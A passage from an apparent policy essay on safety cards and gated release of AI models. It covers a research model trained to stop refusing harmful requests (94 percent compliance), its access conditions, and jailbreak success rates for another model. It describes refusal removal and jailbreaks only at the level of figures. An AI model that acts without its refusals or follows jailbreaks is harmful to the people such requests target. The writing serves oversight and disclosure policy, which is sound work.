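| Measured hazards | Answered 188 of 200 harmful requests (Larch: 9). Found 41 of 100 software flaws in our test (Larch: 40). | Information |
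| Not tested | Biology, chemistry, and languages other than English | Information |
| Permitted research | Use the model only to study filters, refusals and detection methods, on systems you own or have written permission to test. | Enforceable condition |
| Hosting | Do not give anyone outside your approved project access, including through an API. | Enforceable condition |
| Redistribution | Do not share the weights or any derivative. Send colleagues to this page to apply. | Enforceable condition |
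| Deletion | Delete all copies when your project ends or if we withdraw approval. | Enforceable condition |
| Publication | Please tell us about serious findings 30 days before you publish them. | Request |
| Catalogues | Please leave this model out of general catalogues and automatic model selection. | Request |
| Contact | The laboratory's safety officer, who answers reports of misuse within two working days | Information |

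The line on measured hazards gives both models' results because a single score would be hard to interpret. The altered model answers 94 percent of harmful requests, up from 4.5 percent, but it is no better at finding flaws. A moderator can conclude that the training made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and left its skill about the same. The line on untested subjects keeps readers from assuming that the model is harmless in biology.

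The four conditions are enforceable only because applicants accept them in the research agreement. If anyone could download the model without an agreement, the same conditions would be little more than requests. The agreement binds the people who signed it and perhaps their university, but probably not a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

Legally enforceable conditions can still be difficult to enforce in practice. The laboratory cannot confirm that users have deleted their copies, and it could struggle to prove in court how much a breach had cost it. Its practical options are to withdraw approval, inform the user's employer and, probably most usefully, ask Hugging Face to take down any copy that appears there. Chae and colleagues similarly want hubs to be able to remove or restrict models that people repeatedly misuse, so that developers don't have to depend on lawsuits.

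The line about catalogues is only a request because the people who build them from the hub's data never sign anything.

### Whether a hazard statement attracts misusers

The laboratory's figure of 94 percent would help a moderator, but it could also lead a criminal to choose the model. People who upload uncensored models sometimes advertise them with the same kind of measurement.

The figure for Larch-NoRefusal tells criminals little that is new, because they can already see from the name that the model is meant not to refuse requests, and they can test a similar model in an afternoon. It is more useful to hosts and moderators, who have thousands of models to consider and rarely test them. Because access requires manual approval, a criminal attracted by the figure still can't download the model from that page.

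A precise statement is riskier when the danger isn't obvious. Suppose a laboratory finds that an ordinary-looking protein model can reliably predict which mutations help a particular virus escape a vaccine. If the public card named the virus and gave the model's score, a hostile expert could learn of an ability that nobody outside the laboratory had noticed. The laboratory should state on the public card only that the model has a serious biological hazard and that access is restricted, and should give the details to vetted readers.

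Apertus is a partial precedent. Before release, Xu and colleagues tested each candidate by hand on subjects such as weapons and child sexual abuse. They also tested versions without refusals and gave outside evaluators access to them. They don't publish their criteria because these could help malicious people, but they offer a report of the review on request. They do publish benchmark results, from which an attacker can learn that jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around refusals) often work, but not which ones. The smaller model complied with 1.3 percent of direct harmful requests and 31.5 percent of those using human-written jailbreaks.

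Those results are in the technical report. The model's card, which far more users will see, has a limitations section that mentions inaccuracy and bias but not jailbreaks. Swiss AI could add the two percentages to the card without helping attackers, and a company choosing a model for a public chatbot would learn that it needs its own filters.

The safety-card template should also separate public information from restricted information. It asks developers for the most effective way to bypass a model's safeguards and the least effort this requires. Outside testers and hubs could use both answers, but publishing the method would save attackers a lot of work. Developers should publish a rough estimate of the effort and share the method only with vetted people.

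General warnings should be public even when the model is gated. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5*, an evaluation of the developers' summary of their training data, notes that the Hugging Face copy of the summary is in a gated repository, so readers have to provide contact details to get it. The developers also put the summary on GitHub, where anyone can read it. Gating the only copy of a hazard statement would keep it from journalists, moderators and people worried about being harmed, many of whom don't want to download the model.

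Withholding details also lets developers hide embarrassing results. A reader who asks for a report depends on the developer to send it and can't tell whether it is complete. The developer of a highly capable model should therefore give the full results to an outside reviewer before release and name the reviewer on the public card.
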